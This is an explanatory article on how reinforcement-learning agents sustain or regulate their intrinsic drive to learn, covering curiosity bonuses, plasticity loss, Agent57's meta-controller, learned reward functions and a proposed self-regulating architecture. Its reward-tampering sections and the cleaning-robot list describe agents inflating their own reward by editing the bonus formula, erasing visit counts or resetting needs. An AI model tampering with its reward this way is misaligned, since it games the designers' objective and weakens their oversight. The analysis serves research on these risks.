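# Motivation regulation in learning agents: how an artificial system might keep up its own drive to learn, and the risks

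## What is a learning drive in an artificial agent, and why does it fade?

Some artificial agents earn reward for learning itself. A program that plays a video game may receive a small bonus whenever it reaches a new room, and a simulated robot may receive one whenever an object moves in a way it failed to predict. Engineers add these bonuses because many tasks give no feedback for long stretches, which leaves the agent without guidance. An agent's learning drive is the push to explore and learn that these bonuses create. It tends to weaken as the agent succeeds, because fewer rooms are new and fewer objects move unexpectedly.

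Motivation regulation means controlling how strong an agent's drive to learn is, how long it lasts, and whether it can recover after it fades. In most systems, the designer regulates the drive through a formula that stays fixed during training. An agent can also take over some of this regulation, and it then helps set its own reward.

### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action, and receives a numerical score (the reward). A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. Learning means changing the policy to get more reward over time.

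"Over time" needs an exact meaning, and the usual one is the discounted return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward that comes 100 steps later counts for about 37% as much, and a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 100.

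At the start, the agent does not know which actions bring reward, so it has to divide its time between actions that have brought high rewards so far and actions it has hardly tried. Textbooks call this the exploration–exploitation dilemma. The crudest way to explore is to act at random now and then, which works well enough when rewards are frequent. But if the only reward lies behind ten correct turns in a row, with two choices at each, an agent choosing at random finds it about once in a thousand attempts. With twenty turns, it finds the reward about once in a million. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, note that random exploration needs exponentially more steps as the state space grows, and can fail completely when rewards are rare.

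Intrinsic reward is the common remedy. Extrinsic reward is the reward for the task that the designers want done, such as points in a game; intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own knowledge, memory or internal state. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) draws the line by where the number comes from. Extrinsic reward reaches the agent along with its observations of the environment, and whoever writes the learning algorithm has to take it as it comes. Intrinsic reward is part of the algorithm. Most systems add the two:

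r = r_ext + β · r_int

The weight β is a positive number that sets how much exploration counts relative to the task. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, agents typically train on the sum, while researchers evaluate them on r_ext alone. Some systems drop r_ext and train the agent only on intrinsic reward.

### The main kinds of intrinsic reward

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes knowledge-based rewards, which an agent gets for learning about its environment, from competence-based rewards, which it gets for reaching new goals or mastering new skills.

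The plainest knowledge-based reward is the count bonus. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, the bonus is

r_int = 1/√N(s)

and some versions use 1/N(s) instead. In a maze, a corridor pays 1 on the agent's first visit and 0.1 on its hundredth. Exact counting breaks down when the agent sees through a camera, because no two images are quite the same. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) therefore replaced the count with a pseudo-count. The agent keeps a predictor that assigns each observation a probability, and the pseudo-count follows from how much that probability shifts after the agent sees the observation once more: a big shift means the observation was unfamiliar. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work this out for a toy predictor with four possible observations, which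 starts by giving each a probability of one quarter. The pseudo-count of an observation comes out as exactly the number of earlier sightings plus one, so in this simple case the estimate agrees with honest counting.

Prediction error rewards the agent for being wrong. The agent trains a model f that forecasts the next state from the current state s and the action a, and the reward is the distance between the forecast and the state s′ that actually follows:

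r_int = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) gives this formula up to a scaling factor. If a robot nudges a cup, predicting that it will slide, and the cup tips over instead, the robot gets a large reward. In a probabilistic version, often called surprise, the reward is −log₂ q, where q is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. The reward is 1 bit for an event the agent gave a probability of 1/2, 3 bits for a probability of 1/8, and zero for an event it was certain would happen.

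Being wrong is a poor guide if the agent can never become right. Learning progress pays for the improvement instead:

r_int = (average error over an earlier window) − (average error over a recent window)

An agent whose error in predicting a swinging door falls from 0.5 to 0.3 gets a reward of 0.2. If its error stays constant, at 0.5 or any other level, it gets no reward. There are many variants of this scheme. *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compares 14 intrinsic rewards, including one that uses the absolute difference in error between the two windows, so the agent is rewarded whether its error falls or rises.

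Information gain applies to agents that hold explicit beliefs. Suppose the agent gives each possible world a probability, q before an observation and p after it. The reward is the amount by which the observation moved those beliefs:

r_int = Σ p · log₂(p/q), summed over the possible worlds

Viteri and colleagues give the example of a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring one day. The agent initially assigns each outcome a probability of 1/2. If it looks at a sensor that reveals whether the alarm will ring, it gets a reward of 1 bit either way, because the probability of the revealed outcome doubles from 1/2 to 1. Looking again would give a reward of 0.

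Homeostatic reward has a different ancestry, in models of hunger and thirst. The agent has internal needs that grow over time, and reward consists in bringing them back towards a set point. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gives each need h a value between 0 and 1 and a weight w, combines them into a total drive V, and pays the agent for each reduction:

V = Σ w·h²

r_int = V(before) − V(after)

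Each need in that study corresponds to an event, such as seeing a new view, picking up an object or toggling a door. Suppose a single need has weight 1 and a level of 0.5. If picking up a key lowers it to 0.2, the drive falls from 0.25 to 0.04 and the agent receives a reward of 0.21. If the need then grows by 0.01 per step, the agent receives a small negative reward at each step. After thirty steps the need is back at 0.5 and the negative rewards add up to -0.21, so the total reward over the cycle is zero. Metoyer shows that with positive weights, the intrinsic return of an episode can never exceed the drive at its start, whatever the policy. He also cites a theorem by Keramati and Gutkin, on which this line of work rests, that seeking this kind of reward is equivalent to seeking physiological stability.

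### Why most of these rewards fade

Most of the formulas above give smaller rewards as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. The count bonus shrinks by construction: it is 1 on the first visit, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. It never reaches exactly zero, and in Viteri and colleagues' alarm example, every policy collects an infinite total of count bonuses over unlimited time but averages zero per step. Neither the total nor the average can therefore be used to tell a good explorer from a bad one.

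When the reward is prediction error, it fades as the model's forecasts improve. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, identify a premise behind intrinsic rewards in general, that the reward for a given state only decreases. Count-based rewards satisfy this premise, but rewards based on a learned model do so only as long as the model does not forget, since states it has forgotten become rewarding again.

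Randomness can also keep prediction error from fading. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) recounts the standard example, the "noisy TV", which changes channels at random and so produces the highest possible prediction error while providing no information. Caron and colleagues explain that prediction error mixes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive, with aleatoric uncertainty, which is the environment's own randomness and never shrinks. Information gain responds only to the epistemic part, and they prove that bonuses based on it converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about how the environment works. Learning progress should also average about zero in front of the television, because prediction errors there do not shrink.

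The alarm machine is a precise example of the same problem. At start-up the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves a display dark. Play keeps the display lit with random digits and colours, drawn by a rule the agent already knows, and never reveals whether the alarm will ring. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, every policy that maximises surprise chooses play, even though the display teaches the agent nothing new. Policies that maximise the count bonus also choose play over any horizon of at least 64 steps, because the lit display produces a wider range of observations. A drive that stays strong is therefore no evidence that the agent is still learning, which matters for any scheme meant to sustain a drive.

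Two kinds of reward do not follow the pattern. Homeostatic reward comes back whenever a need with a non-zero refill rate grows again. Empowerment, a competence-based reward, measures how much influence the agent's actions have over what it will observe next. It does not depend on novelty, so a working light switch gives the agent as much influence on the thousandth day as on the first. In the alarm example, empowerment also gives more reward for the lit display, which responds to the agent's buttons, than for the answer about the alarm.

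### Why designers want the drive to fade

An agent that maximises the weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward can neglect its task if the intrinsic reward never fades. Suppose the intrinsic reward has weight β = 0.1, the discount factor is γ = 0.99, and some corner of the environment gives an intrinsic reward of 1 per step that never declines. Staying there forever is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. If finishing the task brings a single extrinsic reward of 5, the agent stays in the corner. If a count bonus replaces the permanent reward, the corner gives at most 0.01 per step after ten thousand visits. Staying from then on is worth at most 0.1, so the agent does much better by finishing the task.

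Caron and colleagues point out that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving. If the bonus persists, it may pull the trained policy away from the best solution of the original task, so they consider it essential that the bonus fades to zero once the agent understands its surroundings. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* describes decay as a way to make the agent visit each state often enough to estimate it reliably, and then stop. A designer can also reduce β on a schedule, but unlike a bonus computed from the agent's knowledge, a schedule doesn't adjust to what the agent has learned.

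A fading bonus makes learning harder. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that a bonus which starts high and falls keeps changing the values the agent is trying to learn. The agent needs more data to estimate how much future reward each action brings when part of that reward keeps shrinking. The estimates also lag, so an action that once earned a large bonus stays somewhat overvalued after the bonus has gone.

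How fast the bonus fades also matters. Over ten thousand visits to one state, a bonus of 1/√N adds up to roughly 200 and a bonus of 1/N to roughly 10, so the choice of exponent determines how long the agent keeps coming back. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* concludes that, in theory, bonuses proportional to immediate information gain make an agent explore too little for near-optimal behaviour, compared with bonuses proportional to the inverse square root of the pseudo-count. Information gain is attractive because it vanishes when there is nothing left to learn, but it can apparently also become too small while there is still something to find.

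### When fading does harm

In one kind of failure, the agent uses up its bonus before it has explored enough. An agent in a hall with two long corridors might go partway down the left one, come back, and explore the right one. When it returns to the left corridor, the near part gives almost no reward because the agent has already crossed it several times. The unexplored far end would still give the full reward, but no reward leads the agent there. This is called detachment, a term that *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* takes from Ecoffet and colleagues. It happens because intrinsic reward is attached to states the agent has already seen, so it can draw the agent towards new states only indirectly, by keeping it near the edge of what it has explored.

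Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues consider it a fundamental limitation of vanishing bonuses that once a state is no longer novel, nothing encourages the agent to return to it, even if the agent could learn more from there. Designers can compensate by matching how fast the bonus fades to how fast the agent learns, but this takes careful calibration. The *Never Give Up* agent instead has a bonus that largely resets in every episode (each new play of the game). It was the first algorithm to score above zero on the Atari game *Pitfall!* without human demonstrations or hand-crafted features, with a mean of 8,400 points, and it doubled the performance of its base agent across the hard-exploration games. The agent also differed from its base in other ways, so these results only suggest that the bonus helped. Because a bonus that never vanishes always partly drives the policy and is hard to switch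 off, the agent also had to learn a family of policies with different values of β, including one with β = 0.

A changing world causes a different failure. Decay makes sense if the environment is stationary, meaning that its patterns don't change, because once the agent has enough samples of a place, it never needs to return. If a locked gate opens after the agent's four-hundredth visit, the count bonus at the gate stays at 0.05 and doesn't reflect the change. Dyna-Q+, an agent that Richard Sutton described in 1990, addresses this with a bonus for each state that grows with the time since the last visit. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity* credits it with solving the problem but adds that it relies on a model of the environment, which is hard to obtain in large and complex settings.

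Experiments support the idea that the form of the reward matters. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), an agent collected objects, and the rewards for two of them, A and C, swapped every 250 episodes. The agent's intrinsic reward was learned over many simulated lifetimes. An agent with this reward recovered quickly after each swap, faster than the comparison agents. A few episodes before a swap was due, the learned reward turned negative and made the agent's choices more random, so the agent was less committed to the object that was about to lose its value. This worked because the swaps came at regular intervals, a pattern that would be missing in a world that changes without warning.

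Linke and colleagues studied less orderly change. Their agent repeatedly chose which of several quantities to observe, and a separate learner tried to predict each one. Some quantities were constant, some were pure noise and some drifted. In one experiment the quantities swapped roles after 50,000 steps, with no signal to the agent. Rewards that require improvement could lead to worse behaviour when the targets kept moving, because a learner that tracks a drifting quantity keeps learning while its error stays level, so it shows no measured progress. Rewards for the amount of learning, such as how far the learner's internal weights had moved, were the most reliable, provided that each learner was "introspective", their term for a learner that raises its own rate of learning when progress is possible and lowers it when it is not. If a learner reacts to noise as strongly as to real change, the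 movement of its weights is a poor measure of what it has learned.

### The capacity to learn is something else

An agent may have a strong incentive to learn and still be unable to. Long training can cause a neural network to lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on material it learned earlier. A network that has lost plasticity may still do well on old material but fail to learn anything new.

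The best-known demonstration is *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. It turned ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses, using random pairs of its 1,000 classes. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or worse. The team's 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, reports a fall from 89% to 77%. In another test, a network learned to recognise five new classes at a time until it had all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another image collection. It was more accurate than a network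 trained from scratch on the same classes up to 40 classes, but 5% less accurate at 100.

A reinforcement-learning experiment in the *Nature* paper separates drive from capacity. A simulated ant-like robot earned reward for moving forwards, and the friction under its feet changed every 2 million steps. A standard algorithm, PPO, learned to walk before the first change but did worse after each one. Even with constant friction, PPO improved for only about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode. The reward for moving forwards stayed the same throughout. Only the network had deteriorated, with most of its units dormant and contributing almost nothing to its output.

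Dohare and colleagues caution that such evidence is less definitive in reinforcement learning, because an agent that behaves badly also collects poor data to learn from. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) raises the same problem. The image experiments avoid it because the network's outputs do not affect which images it is trained on.

Some common techniques, including the Adam optimiser, dropout and normalisation, made the loss of plasticity worse. Penalising large weights helped, but continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to new random values at each step, helped most. It maintained plasticity throughout the experiments, and the team concluded that sustained learning needs a source of random variation in addition to gradient-based updates.

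Later work has complicated that conclusion without settling the cause. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) connects the loss of plasticity to a fall in the effective learning rate. As a network's weights grow, each update changes it proportionately less. Preventing this fall mitigates the loss of plasticity, and raising the rate again can bring back much of the learning seen early in training. On this account, part of the remedy is to adjust the step size, which doesn't require replacing any units. *AltNet* (2025) states that the precise cause remains unknown, so researchers can't measure plasticity directly and have to judge it by performance.

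Researchers also disagree about how artificial the problem is. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that most experiments switch abruptly between tasks, whereas real environments often change gradually, and that blending one task into the next effectively mitigates the loss of plasticity. This is a fair criticism of the ImageNet series, but it explains less well why the ant collapsed on a floor of constant friction, and it fits poorly with newer evidence from language models.

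That evidence comes from Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*. They trained eight GPT-style models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding the word-embedding table), on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (word fragments) per turn. After each full cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight. Practice in other languages helped the larger models at first, but every model eventually became slower to learn. The decline began right after the first cycle for the two smallest models and only after the seventh for a model of 83 million parameters. Larger models declined later, but the delay grew less than proportionally with size, so the researchers conclude that size alone is unlikely to prevent the loss. Declines also appeared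 when the mix of languages stayed constant, without abrupt changes. The largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards, so how far the trend extends is uncertain.

The question is already practical for robots that learn on the job. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) treats plasticity, the ability to keep learning, as crucial for them and observes that the known countermeasures to its loss aim as much to keep optimisation stable as to keep the network expressive. Most AI products avoid the issue by not learning in use. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) says that current models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed; human experts gather new data and build a new model. Such a system has no learning drive in operation, whatever rewards were used to train it.

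If an agent keeps training but loses capacity to learn, its drive can become distorted, because several intrinsic rewards are calculated from the learner itself. The formulas imply two opposite errors. If the forecasting model can no longer learn, a reward based on prediction error stays high in unfamiliar places, and the agent keeps collecting it there without learning anything. A reward based on learning progress drops to zero in the same places, as if there were nothing left to discover. Restoring the drive would correct neither error, because the model would still be unable to learn.

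### Reward tampering and goal stability

Reward tampering is an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the rule that computes the reward, for instance by editing the code for the bonus formula. In input tampering, it falsifies the rule's inputs. Metoyer, who follows a classification by Everitt and colleagues, gives the example of an action that sets all of an agent's needs to zero. The unchanged formula then produces a reward as if the agent had met those needs.

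Goal stability is the persistence of an agent's goals while it learns or modifies itself. It matters for learning drives because an agent that maximises r_ext + β · r_int has the whole sum as its goal. If β increases, or the intrinsic reward recovers after fading, the balance between the task and exploration shifts even though the task has not changed.

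## How could an agent keep its own learning drive up?

An agent whose intrinsic reward has faded can bring it back in several ways, which differ in how far its control reaches into the process that produces the reward. From the shallowest to the deepest, the agent can:

1. choose situations that still teach it something;
2. set its own goals, or make them harder or easier;
3. adjust β, the weight of curiosity against the task;
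4. change the memory or the needs that the intrinsic reward reads;
5. rewrite the rule that computes the reward.

A cleaning robot with a count bonus that has been through every room of a house hundreds of times could raise its intrinsic reward in several ways. It could go out into the garden, or set itself the goal of crossing the living room without touching the rug and collect a reward when it succeeds. It could also multiply its bonus by ten, erase its visit counts, or replace the formula 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, with the constant 1. Only the garden and the rug goal are likely to teach it something new. Erasing the counts sends the robot back through the same rooms, which helps only if someone has moved the furniture.

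The list does not include a way to judge whether a change was good. Most of the working systems below use a score the agent cannot award itself, such as points in a game.

### Choosing what to learn from

At the shallowest level, the agent changes its experience but not its reward. Human infants appear to do this when they look at visual sequences of intermediate complexity more than at very simple or very complicated ones. An artificial agent can choose where to go next and which of its stored experiences to study. Many agents keep a large memory of past steps and train on samples from it. In prioritised experience replay, a common technique, the agent samples a step more often if its estimate of future reward there was badly wrong.

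This kind of control is limited by what the environment offers. An agent in a sealed room can choose perfectly and still run out of things to learn about the room as it is. It can learn more if it also invents things to do there.

### Setting goals by learning progress

*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that picks its own goals and decides which kind to practise. The agent controls a simulated robot arm at a table with two cubes on it. It has four kinds of goal: reach a point with the gripper, push a cube to a spot on the table, pick a cube up and place it somewhere, and stack one cube on the other. The researchers can add impossible goals as distractions, such as pushing a cube that moves around out of reach.

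The agent chooses among these kinds by learning progress, which it measures on itself:

1. In a tenth of its episodes, the agent tests itself. It takes a random goal, switches off the random noise it normally uses for exploration, and records 1 for success or 0 for failure.
2. Its competence at a kind of goal is the average of its last *l* results there.
3. Its learning progress (LP) is its current competence minus its competence *l* tests earlier.
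4. It picks the next kind of goal with a probability that depends on the size of this difference, then draws a specific target at random and attempts it.
5. It trains on its stored experience, dividing the training among the kinds of goal by the same probabilities.

With N kinds of goal, the probability of choosing kind i is

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) · |LP(i)| / Σ|LP|

where ε is the share of choices that ignore progress. Suppose ε is 0.4. The arm always succeeds at reaching and always fails at stacking, its success at pushing has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, and its success at picking up has risen from 0.1 to 0.2. It then chooses pushing 55% of the time, picking up 25%, and the other two 10% each. The random share lets it check that it can still reach, and lets it notice when stacking comes within its ability.

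Because the formula uses the absolute value of progress, the agent also returns to skills it is losing. If the arm gets worse at pushing, progress on that goal becomes negative, and the agent practices pushing again. Its interest in a goal can therefore recover after fading, even though the reward rule has not changed.

During training, the agent learns more from each attempt by relabelling it with a different goal. If the arm pushes a cube and misses the target by ten centimetres, the agent can treat the place where the cube ended up as the target. It substitutes goals in this way for 80% of the samples, and it can also use an attempt at one kind of goal to train another. It then computes the reward for the substituted goal, which is 0 if the outcome meets the goal and −1 if not.

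Colas and colleagues report that the agent worked through goals of increasing complexity and returned to the ones it was forgetting. When they added distracting goals or changed the arm's body, it also coped better than an agent that chose goals at random. They measured success in test episodes that the agent could not train on, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own estimate of its progress.

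The agent's estimate of its own progress can be unreliable. If its success rate on a goal stays at one half and *l* is 50, chance alone gives its measured progress a standard deviation of 0.1. Goals it always or never reaches produce no such noise. The choice of measure also matters. Colas and colleagues cite earlier work in which choosing goals by learning progress, computed from errors in the agent's value estimates, did no better than choosing them at random.

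In this design, the policy earns reward for reaching the current goal, and learning progress only determines which goal comes next. This separation is useful because a policy rewarded directly for |LP| could gain reward by forgetting. If its competence at a skill fell from 0.9 to 0.5 and then returned to 0.9, it would earn 0.4 each way with no net improvement. The same question of which part of the system is rewarded for learning progress arises with language models that write their own training tasks.

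### Adjusting the weight of curiosity

The Never Give Up agent learned a family of policies with different values of β, but gave each the same amount of playing time. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a meta-controller, the part of an agent that controls when, what and how the rest of it learns. Its meta-controller is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs.

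The options are 32 pairs of a curiosity weight β and a discount factor γ. Pairs with strong curiosity have a short horizon, and pairs with weak curiosity have a long one. The discount factors run from 0.99 to 0.9999, which corresponds to looking roughly 100 to 10,000 steps ahead. The meta-controller works in a loop:

1. At the start of an episode, it picks one pair.
2. The agent plays the whole episode with the policy for that pair.
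3. The meta-controller records the game score for the episode, without any curiosity bonus.
4. It updates its estimate of how well each pair does, using only the last 160 episodes, because older scores come from an agent that has since changed.
5. For the next episode, it picks a random pair half the time. Otherwise it takes the pair with the best recent average, after adding an allowance for pairs it has rarely tried.

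Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games of the Atari set. Never Give Up had beaten it on 51. On games such as *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider*, the best-scoring pair of curiosity strength and time horizon was exploratory early in training, then shifted towards weaker curiosity and longer horizons. On *Hero*, strong curiosity was generally best throughout. The meta-controller can therefore weaken the drive in one game and maintain it in another without a schedule from the designer.

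It is less clear how much of the result comes from regulating curiosity. The agent also gained separate networks for the two kinds of reward and a longer training window, and it needed all of these improvements to reach the human level on the ten hardest games. When the team added a meta-controller to R2D2, an agent without a curiosity bonus, the controller could adjust only the discount factor, yet the score on those ten games rose by close to 20 percentage points. The gain was more modest when they added it to Never Give Up with separate networks, where it could also adjust β. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better control of how much weight the agent gives to future rewards, rather than from regulating its curiosity.

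A small experiment shows why the meta-controller's reward should consist of game points. An agent starts in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares that contains one coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A policy that maximizes only the coin reward goes straight to the coin. The policy that maximizes the sum of the coin reward and the curiosity bonus avoids the coin and visits all the other squares, so it earns nothing from the task. A meta-controller rewarded only for coins will stop selecting such a policy. If its reward included the curiosity bonus, it could raise its score by selecting a large β, whether or not the extra exploration improved the game score.

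Because the meta-controller judges pairs by game points, every pair has the same score until the agent earns its first point in a hard game. Until then, the meta-controller has no basis for preferring any pair and depends on its random choices and its allowance for rarely tried pairs. Learning can also be very slow. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human benchmark on *Skiing*.

### Changing what the reward reads

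Agent57 also shows how much depends on the memory behind an intrinsic reward. Its curiosity bonus is a product:

r_int = (novelty within this episode) × (long-term novelty, limited to between 1 and 5)

In Never Give Up, the novelty bonus has two factors. The first is based on a memory of the current episode, so it recovers in the next one. The second, long-term novelty, fades slowly over training. The designers decided when the memory is cleared. An agent that could clear it itself could restore the bonus at any time and keep collecting it in the same few rooms forever.

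Clearing a memory is sometimes right, because old visit counts don't reflect changes in the world. But clearing it raises the bonus by the same amount whether or not anything has changed.

An agent can manipulate its needs in the same way. When Metoyer let an agent reset its needs to zero without penalty, it learned its task worse than an agent with no intrinsic reward. At the deepest level, the rule itself changes.

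### Rewriting the reward rule

Changing the reward rule sounds like the most dangerous option, but a body of research treats it as a way to build better learners. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced the optimal-reward idea: a reward is good if an agent that learns from it does well by some outside standard. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, take evolution as the model. Evolution favours reproduction, but animals pursue food, warmth and novelty. Formally, the best reward is

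r* = the reward r that maximises the average of F(h)

where h is the history of a whole lifetime that the agent spends learning from r, in an environment drawn at random, and F is the outside score for that lifetime, called fitness. The candidates include a reward that pays for fitness directly, so the best reward can never do worse than that one. It can do better because agents are limited: they learn slowly and live for a finite time, and rewards for intermediate steps can help them.

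Animal research gives some reason to think that evolution found curiosity this way. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to get to one. Monkeys press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. This part of the drive seems to be built into animals rather than learned by associating exploration with food, because such an association fades unless food keeps renewing it, while the chance to explore continues to motivate animals without any food.

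The team tested the idea in a 6-by-6 grid with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which escapes unless the agent eats it in the step after opening the box. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The team compared 54,000 reward functions. The best one gave a less negative reward when a box had just opened than in other states where the agent was hungry, so the agent played with the boxes while they were still empty. When the food arrived, the agent already knew how to get to the boxes and open them. With the best function that rewarded only eating, the agent tended to wait beside one box for it to close.

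That search tried rewards one after another, which is feasible only when there are few features to consider. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, replaced it with gradient ascent, which repeatedly makes small changes in the direction that improves a score. Their agent has a policy with parameters θ and an intrinsic reward with parameters η. Each round goes as follows:

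1. The agent acts, and the algorithm records what happened.
2. The algorithm adjusts θ to increase the weighted sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward, which gives a new policy θ′.
3. It estimates how a small change in η would have altered θ′, and how that alteration would have affected the extrinsic reward.
4. It changes η in the direction that increases extrinsic reward alone.

In symbols, with J_ex for the expected extrinsic return, the third step multiplies two gradients:

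∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ′ J_ex · ∇_η θ′

The intrinsic reward therefore affects performance on the task only through what the policy learns from it. If η rewards something useless, the new policy gets less reward from the task, and the next adjustment of η pushes that intrinsic reward down.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari games. The learner scored higher with the added reward than without it on every game, and by more than 10% on nine. The researchers tuned the new components for each game but kept the standard settings for the baseline, which probably exaggerates the gains. They also tested the method on five simulated bodies that had to learn to move while receiving extrinsic reward only every 20 steps. It helped on four but did worse than the baseline on the fifth, a four-legged "ant".

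The learned reward in that study depended only on the current observation and action, so it could not take into account where the agent had already been. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* made the reward depend on the agent's history across its whole lifetime and trained it over many lifetimes. In one test, the agent had 200 episodes per lifetime to find and exploit an invisible goal that moved only between lifetimes. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, then to keep returning there without exploring further. Count bonuses and a reward based on prediction error kept encouraging exploration, which interfered with exploiting the goal. The learned reward thus also regulated curiosity, and it stopped encouraging exploration because each lifetime had only one goal to find.

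A reward learned this way can be reused to train new agents. In the same study, it remained useful after the left-right and up-down controls were reversed, and after a switch to a different learning algorithm. Methods that transferred a policy instead did poorly with the reversed controls, although one of them learned faster when the controls stayed the same.

In 2026, Metoyer extended the search to homeostatic rewards. Each candidate had four needs, for new views, pickups, drops, and opening or closing a door or box. An evolutionary search set three numbers for each need, which were its weight, how far the event relieves it and how fast it refills. The selected function rewards the agent for the first pickup, the first drop and the first opening or closing in each episode. Only the need for new views refills, although Metoyer did not set the search to favour curiosity over the other drives.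 This is a single selected reward, and another run of the search might have selected a different pattern.

On a task not used in the search, this reward beat the task reward alone, a standard novelty bonus, and a reward picked by random search. The agent still solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs with it, compared with all 20 using a reward designed by hand around that task's keys and locked doors.

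In all these studies, the policy has no action that changes its reward rule. A separate procedure changes the rule and evaluates each change by task performance. If the policy could edit its own reward while maximising it, each edit would be evaluated using the edited reward.

### Systems A, B and M

In March 2026, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik proposed an architecture that would combine several of these forms of control in one learning system. At present, engineers decide when a model should learn by prediction and when by reinforcement, and they stop the training when the results look good. Under the proposal, the agent would make these decisions itself.

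System A learns by observing. It builds a model that predicts what will happen next. System B learns by acting, through trial and error. Each helps the other: A gives B predictions to plan with and intrinsic rewards for exploring, while B's actions produce better data for A. System M, for meta-control, decides how the two work together, and never handles the images or motor commands itself. It reads a small set of signals about the state of the agent:

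- **Epistemic signals** report how learning is going, such as prediction error, confidence, novelty and learning gain.
- **Somatic signals** come from the body, such as energy level or damage.
- **Species-specific signals** come from built-in detectors for important things, such as a face, a drop or an object approaching fast.

In response, System M connects and disconnects the other parts. It can switch A or B between learning and using what they already know, give them targets or internal rewards, choose their inputs, and replay old experience from memory. One of the paper's examples is sleep, when the brain shuts out most sensory input and blocks most movement while memory replays the day's events for the rest of the system to learn from. A robot with a System M might likewise stop exploring a new building when its predictions fail there, and study what it has recorded for a while.

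The proposal hard-wires System M's policy, the rule that maps signals to switching actions, for the agent's whole lifetime. One reason is that M needs reliable signals from A and B, but A and B are untrained at birth and need M to organise their training. Animals get around this by inheriting much of the organisation. The authors concede that a fixed controller may seem extreme, given that people learn new ways of learning at school. They argue that a fixed M can still produce new ways of learning by directing attention to a teacher or feeding imagined experience to the other systems. LeCun's earlier design for an autonomous agent also has a fixed component, an intrinsic cost that the agent cannot alter.

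An outer search would tune System M between lifetimes. A set of parameters, like a genome, specifies M and the starting state of A and B. The agent lives and learns, a fitness function scores the result, and the search adjusts the genome for the next generation. People would write only the fitness function and the environments. This applies the optimal-reward idea on a larger scale, optimising the whole organisation of learning. It would take an enormous amount of computation, because each lifetime yields one data point and the search might need millions of lifetimes.

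This is still a blueprint, and the authors think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. It suggests a sensible division of labour, in which the agent regulates its drive from moment to moment but cannot change the rule it uses to do so. The agent can still influence the rule's inputs, however. If System M encourages exploration when prediction error is high, System B can keep the error high by staying near something unpredictable. The authors warn of a related weakness, that agents which pursue internal signals could develop something comparable to addiction, and they suggest that people may need ways to audit System M and intervene in it.

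### What people do, and an objection to self-reward

People often regulate their own motivation. In 2003, the educational psychologist Christopher Wolters reviewed the strategies students use to do this. A student may turn a dull exercise into a game, split an essay into parts small enough to finish in a day, work in the library with her phone off, or promise herself a TV episode after the next chapter.

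The first three have fairly close counterparts in artificial agents. Moving to the library means choosing a situation, splitting the essay means setting nearer goals, and the game adds something to discover or master in a task that offered little. The promised episode is different because the student both makes up the reward rule and gives herself the reward.

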